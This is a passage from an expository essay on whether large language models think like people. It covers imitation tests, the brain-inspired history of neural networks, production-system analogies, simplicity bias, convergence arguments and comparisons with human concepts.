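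Human habits that people rarely write down provide another test. In the alchemy game, people had a habit of trying ingredients in the order they appeared on screen, which no model shared. We would expect models to have this habit if they shared people's search strategy, but the imitation hypothesis gives no reason to expect it, because few people would think to describe it. The result counts against a shared strategy on that task. By contrast, reasoning models wrote more on problems that took people longer, even though people seldom record how long they took. This match could still come partly from text, because people write longer solutions to harder problems.

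The commenter on *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* proposed an experiment that uses no human text. Researchers would generate a partly predictable sequence, play it to people as sound and give it to an untrained transformer as tokens. After both had learned from the first part, the researchers would check whether the rest surprised the people and the transformer in the same places. The commenter gave no results, but even Max H thought we could learn something from such experiments.

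A rare event that comes without warning will surprise any learner, whatever its strategy, so a better test would be a sequence on which people make a characteristic mistake. After five heads in a row, for example, many people feel that tails is due, although the probability of tails on a fair coin is still one half. An LLM might share this expectation because people write about it. A transformer trained only on fair coin flips could not have learned it from us, and should give tails a probability of about one half. If it gave tails a clearly higher probability, that would rule out imitation, one of the two leading explanations, but we would still have to ask whether it did so for the same reason as people.

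The right answer must also be clear. Max H gave an older OpenAI model a transcript that no working Python interpreter could have produced and asked it to predict the next token. A prediction that looks careless may be sensible there, because the rest of a strange transcript might well be strange too.

Finally, researchers could remove an error from the training text and retrain a model. If the error disappeared, imitation would be the likely explanation. Finding every example would be difficult, because a filter can catch articles about the Moses illusion but will miss a forum post by someone who carelessly mixed up two names. It may be more practical to train several small models on text containing different amounts of the error. If the models are imitating, those trained on fewer examples should make the error less often. If they share the strategy that leads people into the error, they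 should keep making it even when examples are scarce.

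## What neural networks took from the brain

The third premise of the Occam's razor argument is that language models and people plausibly share strategies, even before anyone compares their behaviour, partly because the design of neural networks is borrowed from the brain. Researchers did borrow from the brain, but mostly between the 1940s and the 1980s. They took a simplified nerve cell and the idea that a system can learn by changing the strength of its connections.

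### From nerve cells to adjustable weights

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a kind of switch. Each of their units counts the active signals it receives and turns on if the count reaches a threshold. A unit with two inputs computes "and" if its threshold is 2, because both inputs must be active, and "or" if its threshold is 1. Some inputs can block a unit, which gives "not". These operations are enough to build any logic circuit, including ones that do nothing like human thinking. In 1945 John von Neumann used a version of the same units to describe the logic of an electronic computer, so they are an ancestor of pocket calculators as well as LLMs.

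McCulloch and Pitts's units did not learn. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, which multiplies each input by an adjustable weight and adds up the results. When it gives a wrong answer, a simple rule raises or lowers the weights of the active inputs. The perceptron can learn many categories this way, but it can't learn "blue or small, but not both", one of the kinds of rule that people learned in the "wudsy" experiment. Let *b* be the weight for blue, *s* the weight for small and *t* the threshold. The perceptron has to say "yes" to an object that is only blue or only small, so *b* and *s* must each be at least *t*. It has to say "no" to an object that is neither, so *t* must be above zero. But then

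*b* + *s* ≥ 2*t* > *t*

and the perceptron also says "yes" to an object that is both.

An extra layer of units between input and output solves this problem, but Rosenblatt's rule could not train one. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that could train the extra layer by working backwards from the error at the output. Developers still use it to adjust the weights of LLMs. Rumelhart and his colleagues, who called themselves connectionists, were trying to explain the mind. They thought that a child's knowledge of past tenses, for example, might consist of connection strengths rather than stored rules.

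### Hinton's family trees

In the mid-1980s Hinton trained a small network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees contained 104 facts such as "Colin's father is James". Given the first person and the relationship, the network had to produce the second person. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input showed that Colin was English or belonged to the youngest generation. The signal then had to pass through only six units, too few for each of the 24 people to have their own.

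After training on 100 of the facts, the network correctly completed most or all of the other four, depending on its random starting weights. Hinton looked at the six units and found that one separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation and another tracked the branch of the family. With features like these, a network can treat "father" as a move up one generation, whoever the person is, and so correctly complete facts that it wasn't trained on.

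Buntz (2024), in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*, reports a talk in which Hinton called this network a "little language model" because it predicted the last word of a three-word string. He said it combined two theories of meaning. In one, a word's meaning is a set of features, so "lion" and "tiger" have similar meanings because both animals are large, carnivorous and feline. In the other, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. Hinton's network learned the features by predicting the relations.

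Hinton said that LLMs are "the best model we have of how people understand language". He said he had introduced the small network as a theory of how people learn what words mean, rather than as a technology, and that LLMs work in broadly the same way. He said the rival theory, that people understand language by applying symbolic rules, had never worked. He also compared the false statements LLMs make up to errors in human memory. John Dean, a witness in the Watergate scandal, described meetings that never happened, but Hinton thought he was telling the truth as he remembered it.

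None of this shows that LLMs are an accurate model of people. The family-tree experiment showed that a network can discover useful features from relations alone, but Hinton did not compare it with people learning the same trees. Rule-based programs failed partly because of engineering problems, and even the best available model of people may be a poor one.

Resnik, in *Are language models models?*, assesses a similar claim at each of Marr's three levels. He thinks it is clearly false of the hardware, poorly motivated for the algorithm and problematic for the computational theory. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that LLMs model the text they learned from, not human linguistic ability. He thinks that human language needs internal formats, such as trees of phrases within phrases, that are richer than a line of items, and that a transformer supports linear formats at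 best. But neural networks now show some of the behaviour that suggested richer formats in people, so Klein's argument needs evidence beyond behaviour.

### Where attention and residual connections came from

Attention came from machine translation. Early neural translation systems read a sentence one word at a time and compressed it into a single vector before translating it, which worked badly for long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the system draw on all the original words, weighting them differently for each word of the translation. The transformer of 2017, which its designers also tested mainly on translation, can process many elements of a sequence in parallel (Millière 2025, *Transformers*), which makes it less like a human reader than the networks it replaced, which read word by word.

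Residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, came from image recognition. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues found that very deep networks did worse than shallower ones, even on the images they had trained on, although the extra layers could have simply copied their input. They solved this by passing each layer's input straight through and having the layer compute only a change to it. Image networks did take something more specific from the brain, which text-only transformers lack: units that each respond to a small patch of the picture, as some cells in the visual cortex do.

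The word "attention" suggests a closer link to psychology than this history supports. In *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), the statistician Cosma Shalizi recalls the computer scientist Drew McDermott's complaint about "wishful mnemonics", names like "understand" that programmers give to a piece of code before showing that it does any such thing. Human attention selects a few things because we can't process everything at once, whereas a transformer compares each token with every earlier one at every layer.

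Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, tested whether artificial attention does the same job as human attention. They gave leading LLMs Stroop tasks with lists of words and found that the models failed as the lists grew longer. They concluded that artificial attention lacks executive control, the ability to hold back a habitual response. The failures might come from the models' training instead of the attention mechanism, but the result is a good reason not to infer a human ability from the name "attention".

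### Differences between brains and LLMs

Besides their material, brains and LLMs differ in at least five ways that might affect their strategies.

| | Brain | Typical LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Nerve cells send brief electrical pulses, or spikes, whose timing may matter | Units pass on numbers, one layer at a time |
| Connections | Many run in loops, so activity can circulate | Signals pass through the layers once for each token |
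| Learning rule | Connections change mainly in response to nearby activity and chemical signals | Backpropagation traces the output error back to every weight |
| Time of learning | Throughout life | Mostly before release |
| Body | People learn by moving, touching and looking | Training data consist mostly of text and other recordings |

Spiking may be the least important difference between brains and artificial neural networks. Sripada mentioned on the Mindscape podcast that some artificial networks represent quantities by the timing of waves instead of by activations, which may be another way to store the same information. If so, the difference is at Marr's hardware level, and the strategy could be the same.

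Without loops, a network with eighty layers can make at most eighty successive rounds of corrections before it produces a token, while a person can keep working on a sum for as long as it takes. A chain of thought partly makes up for this, because the whole network runs again for each token.

Backpropagation is hard to find in the brain. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, objected in 1989 that nerve cells have no obvious way to send precise error signals backwards. But a different learning rule does not by itself mean a different strategy. A Microsoft Research podcast lists continuous learning and a body among the brain's differences from LLMs, and these probably matter more for what a system knows. For example, someone who has lifted a full kettle knows how heavy it is without having read about it.

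### The comparison with production systems

Sripada bases his case for a similarity of design on a comparison between the transformer and the production systems of cognitive science, not on nerve cells. He and his Michigan colleague Richard Lewis make the comparison in a joint paper. A commenter on the Mindscape episode, relying on an AI search tool, identified the paper as *Cognitive Convergence* (2026).

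A production system consists of a state and a set of rules of the form "if the state is like this, change it like that". Sripada's example is a robot that makes tea. If the kettle is empty, the robot fills it. If the water is cold, the robot boils it, and if the water is hot, the robot pours it. If someone drops ice cubes into the kettle, the robot boils the water again, even though nobody planned for ice cubes. A robot following a fixed list of instructions would make cold tea.

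Allen Newell, John Anderson and other cognitive scientists used such systems to model the mind. The state corresponds to working memory and the rules to skills in long-term memory. In Anderson's theory, ACT-R, the state sits in small stores called buffers, and several rules may match it at once. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) describes how the system chooses between them by utility, a priority it learns from each rule's past success. *Bridging Generative Networks with the Common Model of Cognition* (2024) explains that a rule can also request a memory or select a strategy, and that rules in sequence can carry out logical reasoning.

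In Sripada's mapping, the transformer's state is the residual stream, the running representation that passes from layer to layer. Its rules are in the attention and feed-forward layers. A single rule in a feed-forward layer works roughly like this:

new state = old state + (match between state and condition) × change

Suppose three numbers describe the kettle: how full it is, how cold the water is and how hot it is. The state is (1, 0.8, 0.2). The boiling rule has the condition (0, 1, 0), which picks out coldness, and the change (0, −1, 1). Multiplying the state by the condition entry by entry and adding the results gives a match of 0.8. The layer therefore adds 0.8 × (0, −1, 1) to the state, giving (1, 0, 1), a full kettle of hot water. In attention, the match is between one token's query and another's key, and the change comes from the other token's value. These rules apply by degrees,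 unlike traditional rules, which either apply or don't, so training can improve them through small changes to the weights.

The mapping between ACT-R and transformers is informative, but it fails in several places. ACT-R keeps very little in its buffers, and those limits help it predict where people will struggle, whereas a transformer has access to its whole input. Oh and Linzen (2026) point out that LLMs can accurately recall particular words from many pages back, which human readers cannot do.

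The cycle differs too. A production system can apply the same rule again whenever the state matches its conditions, whereas each transformer layer has its own rules and uses them once per token. A model that needed the boiling rule both early and late would therefore have to learn it in two layers. Chain of thought is closer to a production system, because the model can use all its rules again for each new token. Transformers also apply many rules at once, while ACT-R picks one, but this is a weaker objection because some production systems, such as EPIC, can also apply several at once.

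An even bigger problem is that the mapping holds for any transformer, including one with random weights that produces gibberish. It describes the form that rules must take, but not which rules the network has learned. The form also excludes little. Sripada himself notes that Emil Post, the mathematician who introduced production systems in the 1940s, showed that they can express any computable function. Calling both the mind and an LLM production systems therefore comes close to saying only that both compute.

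*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) shows how to build simple production systems inside a kind of transformer, but it stresses that its results concern what such networks can compute, not what they learn. Some older evidence about learning comes from Michael Dawson, who recalls in Open Education Alberta's *Can Large Language Models Inform Cognitive Science?* that he trained a network in the 1990s to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and found a production system inside it. His networks don't always contain one, though, and a few if-then rules may simply be a good way to sort mushrooms.

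Lewis has looked for evidence to support the comparison. His earlier production-system model of reading predicts that people slow down when several words in memory compete for the same role. In "The problem in the classrooms were solved", the plural "were" matches "classrooms", which then competes with the real subject, "problem". Sripada reports that people read such sentences more slowly and that transformers spread their attention over both nouns. This is a real similarity in behaviour and internal processing. But any memory that finds items by their content is likely to confuse similar ones, whether or not it belongs to a production system.

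### Attention and the hippocampus

Some researchers compare attention with the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need to form new memories of events. Neuroscientists often describe the hippocampus as an associative memory, which recovers a whole memory from a part, as when a few notes bring back a song. Similarly, in attention, a query that partly matches a key retrieves the value paired with that key.

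*Key-value memory in the brain* (2025), by Samuel Gershman, Ila Fiete and Kazuki Irie, proposes that the brain also separates the information it uses to find a memory (the key) from the memory itself (the value), much as a library keeps a catalogue as well as the books. Keys need to be easy to tell apart, while values need to be complete. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may store the keys and the outer layers of the brain may store the values.

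James Whittington and colleagues (2022) modified a transformer to update its encoding of position step by step, then trained it on tasks that involved moving through space. It developed units like place and grid cells, the brain cells that respond to an animal's location. They also showed that this transformer was mathematically close to an existing model of the hippocampus. The ordinary transformers in LLMs encode position in other ways, so the result is evidence about a related model, not directly about LLMs.

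*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) is about induction heads, which are common in LLMs. Suppose a prompt contains "lamp, river" and later repeats "lamp". In an earlier layer, an attention head, one of the layer's separate attention units, may add to the vector at "river" the information that "lamp" came before it. An induction head in a later layer can then find the word that followed "lamp" and make "river" more likely to come next. Induction heads could explain why, as Sripada reported, recalling a word from a list makes LLMs more likely to recall the next one.

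People show the same tendency, but psychologists often explain it by a mental context that changes gradually through the list. Recalling "lamp" brings back the context in which the person heard it, which then helps them recall "river". The two mechanisms are broadly alike in that both use one item to reach its neighbour, but the induction head searches an exact record of the prompt, while the person has to rebuild a context that may have faded.

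*Associative memory inspires improvements for in-context learning* (2024) uses ideas from associative memory to modify the transformer, but rightly leaves open whether the new connections correspond to any in the hippocampus. The similarity in how brains and transformers retrieve information is still better evidence for the third premise than the fact that both are built from simple units, because retrieval is a step in a strategy.

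### How much a shared design can show

Networks built from the same units can solve a problem in very different ways. Suppose a light starts off, and you have a list of 64 instructions, each either "flip the switch" or "leave it". A person would probably follow the list from top to bottom and keep track of the light, which takes 64 steps. A network could combine the instructions in pairs, since two flips cancel out, and finish in six rounds, much like the machine that added numbers in pairs. Bingbin Liu and colleagues (2022), whose work Klein draws on, showed that transformers can learn shortcuts of this general kind.

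An LLM is therefore about as likely to have brain-inspired units whether or not it shares our strategy on a given task, so these units should be almost no evidence either way.

Independent reinvention would be stronger evidence. If engineers who had never heard of Newell or Anderson needed the same design to make their networks work, many intelligent systems may need it. Sripada believes this happened with production systems, and that the shared architecture then limits which solutions training can reach.

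But the two fields were not fully independent. Lewis told Sutton that many of the core ideas behind these systems came out of cognitive science. *The Antecedents of Transformer Models* finds forerunners there for several parts of the transformer, including its codes for word order. Kaiming He and colleagues added residual connections to make deep image networks trainable, a problem that has no clear counterpart in working memory. The transformer's designers may also have reinvented a *theory* of the mind. If Newell and Anderson were wrong about people, resembling their theory does not make a transformer more like a person.

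It also matters whether a feature came from the designers or from training. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a system that developed under other pressures comes to share a feature of human cognition, that feature may well be something intelligence needs in general. Its example is modularity, the division of a system into specialised parts. Sripada concedes that the residual stream did not emerge in this way, because engineers build it into a transformer before training.

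## Whether difficult tasks and simple solutions force convergence

Another part of the third premise of the Occam's razor argument is that LLMs and people learn under similar pressures. Both have to make good predictions with limited resources, and both learn about the same world. If only a few strategies can do this well, an LLM and a person might arrive at the same one separately, which researchers call convergence. For example, octopuses and people independently evolved eyes with a lens and a retina. But the details can differ even when the general solution is the same. Human nerve fibres run in front of the retina, which creates a blind spot that octopuses don't have because their fibres run behind it.

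### Simple theories and simple functions

Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between theories. It doesn't settle whether networks tend to learn simple functions, a tendency called simplicity bias. Even a network with a strong simplicity bias could work in a way that no person does. The bias supports the view that language models think like people only if the function that is simplest for the network is also the one people compute.

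The bias is well documented in small networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. The inputs are like a form with seven questions, and the output is like a decision to accept or reject it. There are 128 ways to fill in the form, and therefore 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible rules for deciding. "Accept if the answer to question 1 is yes" is a very short rule. Most of the others have no pattern, so the only way to describe them is to list all 128 decisions.

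Mingard and colleagues set a network's weights at random a hundred million times and recorded which rule it happened to follow before any training. They estimated each rule's complexity, *K*, by how far a compression method could shorten its list of decisions. Simple rules came up far more often than complex ones, roughly according to this formula:

probability of a rule ∝ 2<sup>−*K*</sup>

Each extra bit of complexity therefore halves a rule's probability. There are also roughly twice as many rules with each extra bit, so the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to follow some simple rule as some complex one. If every rule were equally likely instead, we would almost always get one with no pattern.

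This matters once training begins. After a network has learned the right decisions for 64 of the forms, 2<sup>64</sup> rules still fit everything it has seen. A learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than chance on the remaining forms. The trained networks did much better than chance when the true rule was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by starting some networks with larger random weights. These networks still gave the simplest rules about 10<sup>25</sup> times the average probability, but they generalised worse. Complex rules are so numerous that even a slightly weaker bias is not enough to offset their number. If each extra bit reduced a rule's probability by a factor of 2<sup>0.9</sup> instead of 2, the rules with 100 extra bits would together be about a thousand times as likely as the simple ones.

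Networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern. Mingard and colleagues are more cautious about LLMs. They suspect that much of the progress of models like GPT-4 comes from other biases, which training introduces.

Their result also doesn't settle whether strategies are shared, because they measured the complexity of functions, which are mappings from inputs to outputs, not of procedures. Ann and Ben compute the same function, so a preference for simple functions can't favour one method over the other. Such a preference may also make networks less likely to learn human errors. "Add the numbers correctly" is a simpler rule than "add them correctly but sometimes forget to carry", so a network will learn the second only if its training data favour it.

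A simple function can also be a shortcut that people don't use. If most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, a network can learn to tell the animals apart by the colour of the ground. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that we should be suspicious of simple solutions to problems that took evolution millions of years to solve. It proposes first training a deliberately limited network, because if even that network does well, the data probably contain a shortcut. So on hard tasks, the simplest solution that fits the training data may be less like the one people use than a more complicated solution would be.

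### Memorising urns or learning a general rule

Simplicity also competes with accuracy. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied this trade-off in small transformers that learn from examples in the prompt. In one task, the transformer sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next one. Its training data come from a fixed set of urns, each with its own mix of colours.

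Suppose a transformer is trained on only two urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 10%, and is then given a sample of three red balls and one blue. If it has memorised the urns, it can infer that the sample almost certainly came from the 90% urn and give the next ball a 0.89 probability of being red. If it has learned a general rule, it can count the balls and add an imaginary one of each colour, which gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 0.67. Memorising works better for the training urns, while the general rule works better for a new urn with 60% red balls.

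Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers trained on few urns behaved as if they had memorised them, while those trained on many behaved as if they had learned the general rule. With an intermediate number, they started close to the general rule and moved to memorising during training. The researchers explain this as a rational compromise. A list of urns becomes more complex with each urn added, while the complexity of the general rule stays the same. But memorising predicts the training data better, and with enough training this advantage outweighs the extra complexity. A formula based on this idea, with three adjustable numbers, predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

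This approach, called rational analysis, comes from cognitive science, where researchers explain behaviour as the best adaptation to a task under given limits. These transformers had the same design and the same kind of task, but they learned different strategies because they had seen different numbers of urns or trained for longer. So even if two rational learners in the same situation should behave alike, sharing a kind of task does not guarantee that they will. A person could not memorise a thousand urns and would probably have to rely on the general rule, whatever the transformer did. The formula also predicts outputs without using the network's weights, so it describes what the transformer computes better than how it computes it.

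### The shortest description of human text

A more ambitious argument for convergence starts from the link between prediction and compression. A program that predicts text well can also store it in less space, because a token with probability *p* needs only about −log₂ *p* bits, which is an LLM's training error in different units. The full description of a text is then the program plus these bits:

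total length = length of the program + bits needed to store the text with its help

What people write depends on how they think, so the shortest description of a vast amount of human text would probably include a model of human thought. If training leads networks towards short descriptions, the argument goes, it should lead them towards human thought too. Mingard and colleagues also see possible links between simplicity bias, compression in LLMs and Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs.

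One problem is that a short program can take a very long time to run. The laws of physics may fit on a few pages, so a program that simulated the universe until people evolved and started writing might be fairly short, but nobody could ever run it. Cannell's claim that an ideal predictor would recreate human brains was about a machine with unlimited computing power, whereas an LLM has only a fixed number of layers for each token. Such a limit can favour a longer program that runs faster, just as a multiplication table takes up more space than the rule for multiplying but gives the answer sooner.

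Which description is shortest also depends on the language it is written in. By a standard theorem, if a program of length *c* can translate one programming language into another, the shortest description of any text in the second language is at most *c* longer than in the first. For a huge text, *c* hardly affects the total length, but the choice of language can still change which method gives the shortest description. Suppose a human method of adding takes 1,000 bits in one language and some other method takes 1,200. In another language the lengths could be reversed, as long as the translator is at least 200 bits long. A transformer is built from multiplications and additions of long lists of numbers, so the methods that are short for it may not be short for a brain.

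Much human text also has causes outside the mind. Rainfall records depend on the weather, gene sequences depend on evolution, and many of the sums on the internet come from calculators. The shortest description of all this text would include models of weather and arithmetic as well as models of people. The argument doesn't imply that an LLM would use its model of people when it adds two numbers itself.

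A narrower version of the idea has a mathematical proof. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts, such as a topic or a sentiment, generate both the text so far and the next token. They show that, under certain conditions, a network that predicts the next token perfectly will represent these concepts in a simple way:

representation ≈ **A** × log(probability of each combination of concepts, given the text) + **b**

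**A** is a fixed table of numbers and **b** is a fixed list of numbers, so the formula is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but with many numbers at once. Tests on simulated data and on three families of LLMs were consistent with it. The proof makes it more plausible that prediction can recover the causes of a text. But it is an assumption that these causes are *human* concepts, and the result covers only what a network represents, not what it does with these concepts.

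### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition works like hours on a clock, where 7 + 8 is 3. It is a clear case in which the compact solution for a network differs from the one we learn at school, which is to add 7 and 8 to get 15 and then subtract 12.

We could also use rotation. Each hour is 30° of the circle, so 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°. Together they make 450°, which is one full turn and another 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock. A network can do this without measuring any angles. It can store each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, then use two formulas from trigonometry:

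cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*  
sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

For 7, the cosine and sine are about −0.87 and −0.5, and for 8 they are about −0.5 and −0.87. The formulas give 0 and 1, the cosine and sine of 90°. The method needs no carrying and no rule about when to subtract 12.

To choose an answer, the network can then score each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. This gives 1 for the correct answer, 3, but also 0.87 for 2 and 4. A second dial that moves 150° for each hour makes the choice clearer. On this dial, 3 again scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. When the scores from both dials are added, the correct answer gets 2 points, 2 and 4 get zero, and no other candidate gets more than 1.

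In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found this method in a small transformer they had trained to add numbers modulo 113. The transformer first memorised the sums in its training data and only much later learned to solve new ones. They examined its weights and activations and found that it relied on a handful of dials turning at different speeds. Removing those dials from its calculations made its answers much worse, while removing dials that turned at other speeds did no harm.

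The transformer learned a compact, general solution that matched human answers perfectly, but its strategy was unlike ours. People sometimes use rotation too, as when they picture a clock to work out what time it will be in eight hours, but nobody adds by multiplying sines and cosines on several dials at once.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that small changes in a network's design or training could lead it to use a different method, adding the two positions as arrows. The arrows for 7 and 8 point to 210° and 240°, so their sum points to 225°, half of the required 450°. If two numbers are opposite each other, like 1 and 7, their arrows cancel out, and the network has to rely on its other dials. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that these solutions are versions of one abstract algorithm. Whether the networks converged therefore depends on how finely we describe their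 methods, as it did with Ann and her neighbour, though on either description they did not converge on school arithmetic.

### Fewer solutions to harder tasks

Supporters of convergence can reply that modular addition is too easy. In 2024 the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed what they called the contravariance principle, that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so any two systems that can do it are more likely to be alike. A machine that only has to separate tomatoes from cucumbers could go by colour, shape or weight. If it had to recognise ten thousand plants in every season, it would have to combine many features, and fewer solutions would work.

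Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the principle into mathematics. They distinguish two ways in which networks can match. In a weak match, a linear formula converts the activations in one network into those in the other. In a strong match, the individual units correspond. They prove that if two networks match weakly at two neighbouring layers, and the task is hard enough to require most of the units in the earlier layer, most of those units must match strongly:

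share of units that match ≥ units that the task requires / units in the layer

If a layer has 1,000 units and no network of that design could do the task with fewer than 800, at least 80% of the units must correspond.

The reason is that a common kind of unit passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so a graph of its output has a kink at zero. If units in the two networks responded to different mixtures of features, their kinks would fall in different places. A linear formula can't remove a kink, so the next layers would no longer match. Yamins and Nayebi also show that, under further conditions, if the last layers match, the earlier ones must match too. They conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable when both solve hard enough tasks economically.

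The argument for convergence assumes that the networks have no redundant units and that training avoids certain rare arrangements of weights. Yamins and Nayebi leave testing both assumptions to future work. They suspect that LLMs use much of their capacity, since larger ones keep improving, and that evolution favours brains that save energy. Both suggestions are plausible, but a brain also has to survive the loss of some cells, which is a reason to have redundant ones.

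A more serious difficulty for the similarity view is that the backward-spreading result applies to networks that already match at the end, and LLMs and people have different tasks. An LLM has to predict text by everyone from chemists to poets, while each person has to eat, move about and get on with a few hundred others. Even when a hard task leaves only a few solutions, the human one may not be easy for a transformer to learn.

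Evidence from trained networks is mixed but fairly supportive of the general principle. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Ann Huang and colleagues, who found that harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks more similar, even as their weights became more different. In 2025, Christopher Wolfram and Aaron Schein compared several dozen LLMs and found similar representations at similar relative depths, so that a layer halfway through one model resembled a layer halfway through another. Both studies compared artificial networks only with each other. The similarity among LLMs shows that their solutions are not arbitrary, but they could all converge on a solution that people don't use.

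Chaitanya Kapoor and colleagues reported in 2025 that the stronger claim, about individual units, seemed to fail for transformers that process images. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the study compared units in the residual stream, where their own theory predicts only a weak match. The theory predicts that individual units should correspond inside the attention and feed-forward layers.

Sripada said on Mindscape that if brains and transformers both work like production systems, this shared architecture narrows the possible solutions further than task difficulty does alone. He calls this architectural canalization, borrowing the biologist Conrad Waddington's term for a developing organism's tendency to reach the same end state despite disturbances. He described all of this as speculative.

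Canalization surely happens, but it can make models less like people as well as more like them. The production-system form rules out few solutions. The features that rule out more are often ones that brains lack, such as the fixed number of layers that favours a shortcut in the light-switch task.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

LLMs and people may have different tasks, but they share the same world. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things. They gave three reasons to expect convergence: fewer solutions work for a network that has to do more tasks, a larger network is more likely to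 find the best solution, and simplicity bias favours the simpler solutions among those that remain.

To test this, Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked whether items that were close together in one model were also close together in the other. Better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest score was far above chance but only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that the two models shared fewer than two in ten of an item's nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues did not claim to know whether the remaining mismatch was noise or real disagreement.

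Some of the apparent convergence may come from how it is measured. Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that larger networks can score higher on common measures of similarity because of their size alone. When they corrected for this, much of the overall convergence disappeared, although image and text models still partly agreed about which items are neighbours. Yamins and Nayebi think the hypothesis rests mostly on experiments so far, and they expect less agreement between networks with different tasks than between networks with the same one. Comparisons with the brain are also disputed. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) argues that patterns of alignment across brain regions show the limits of models of this type.

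Even complete convergence on the structure of the world would not make an LLM's strategies human. A taxi driver and navigation software can both correctly place the British Museum north of Waterloo Bridge, but the driver may plan a route from one familiar street to the next, while the software compares the lengths of many possible routes. Any competent learner, human or not, would share their representation of where these places are, so this kind of convergence would not make LLMs similar to people in particular.

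Convergence also does little to explain the shared errors described in the argument's first premise. A network that represented reality more accurately should be *less* likely to accept that Moses built the Ark. Convergence could explain the Moses illusion only if the error were a side effect of an efficient way of remembering stories, such as checking only whether a name roughly fits. That could be true, but it needs separate evidence.

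### Beyond human ability

If better learners converge on the best available solution, they will resemble people only to the extent that people have found it. A model that gets better than us may then become less like us. This fits the gambling experiments, in which the more capable models were more rational than people.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to imitate, and became stronger than any person. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that they could read many human chess concepts from its activations, including ones related to king safety. This is good evidence that the demands of a task can lead a network to concepts that people also use.

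Lisa Schut and colleagues then searched AlphaZero for concepts that did not appear in human games. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated some of these concepts, and the grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, so people could learn the new concepts. But people who share a concept with AlphaZero don't necessarily choose moves the way it does, because AlphaZero evaluated tens of thousands of positions a second and a grandmaster considers far fewer.

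## Comparing models with human concepts, reading and brain activity

If LLMs and people have converged on similar solutions, researchers should be able to measure the similarity. They have looked for it in how models and people relate concepts to one another, in how long people take to read each word, and in recordings of brain activity. A match may mean that an LLM and a person use the same strategy, or only that they carry the same information. For example, ice-cream sales and thermometer readings rise and fall together because both depend on the weather, although a shop and a thermometer work very differently.

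### Similarity matrices over concepts

An LLM represents "dog" as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Researchers can't read a matching list from a person's mind, so they compare the relations between concepts instead. They calculate how similar the model's vectors are for every pair in a set of concepts and put the results in a table called a similarity matrix. They make a second matrix from people's similarity ratings or brain responses, then correlate the two. For example, people might rate dog and wolf 9 out of 10 for similarity, dog and car 2, and wolf and car 1, while the model's scores are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. These two sets of scores correlate almost perfectly.

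Two systems can also get matching matrices while relying on different features. One system might sort pictures by shape and another by texture. If all the round objects in the pictures are smooth and all the square ones are rough, both systems will treat the same pairs as similar. Only an object that breaks the pattern, such as a rough ball or a smooth brick, would reveal the difference. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* uses simulations to show that hidden patterns like this in image sets can easily produce high scores for systems that classify objects in very different ways.

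The best evidence that models' concepts resemble people's comes from a reverse dictionary task. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed Meta's LLaMA3-70B examples of descriptions paired with the words they describe. They then gave it a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. The model found the exact word about 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24. They treated the vector from which the model predicted each word as its representation of the concept.

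These vectors matched human judgements fairly well. Similarities between them correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The vectors also put 91% of concepts in the category that people had chosen. When people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out, the vectors predicted their choice 52% of the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and because people disagree with one another, the highest achievable score was about 68%.

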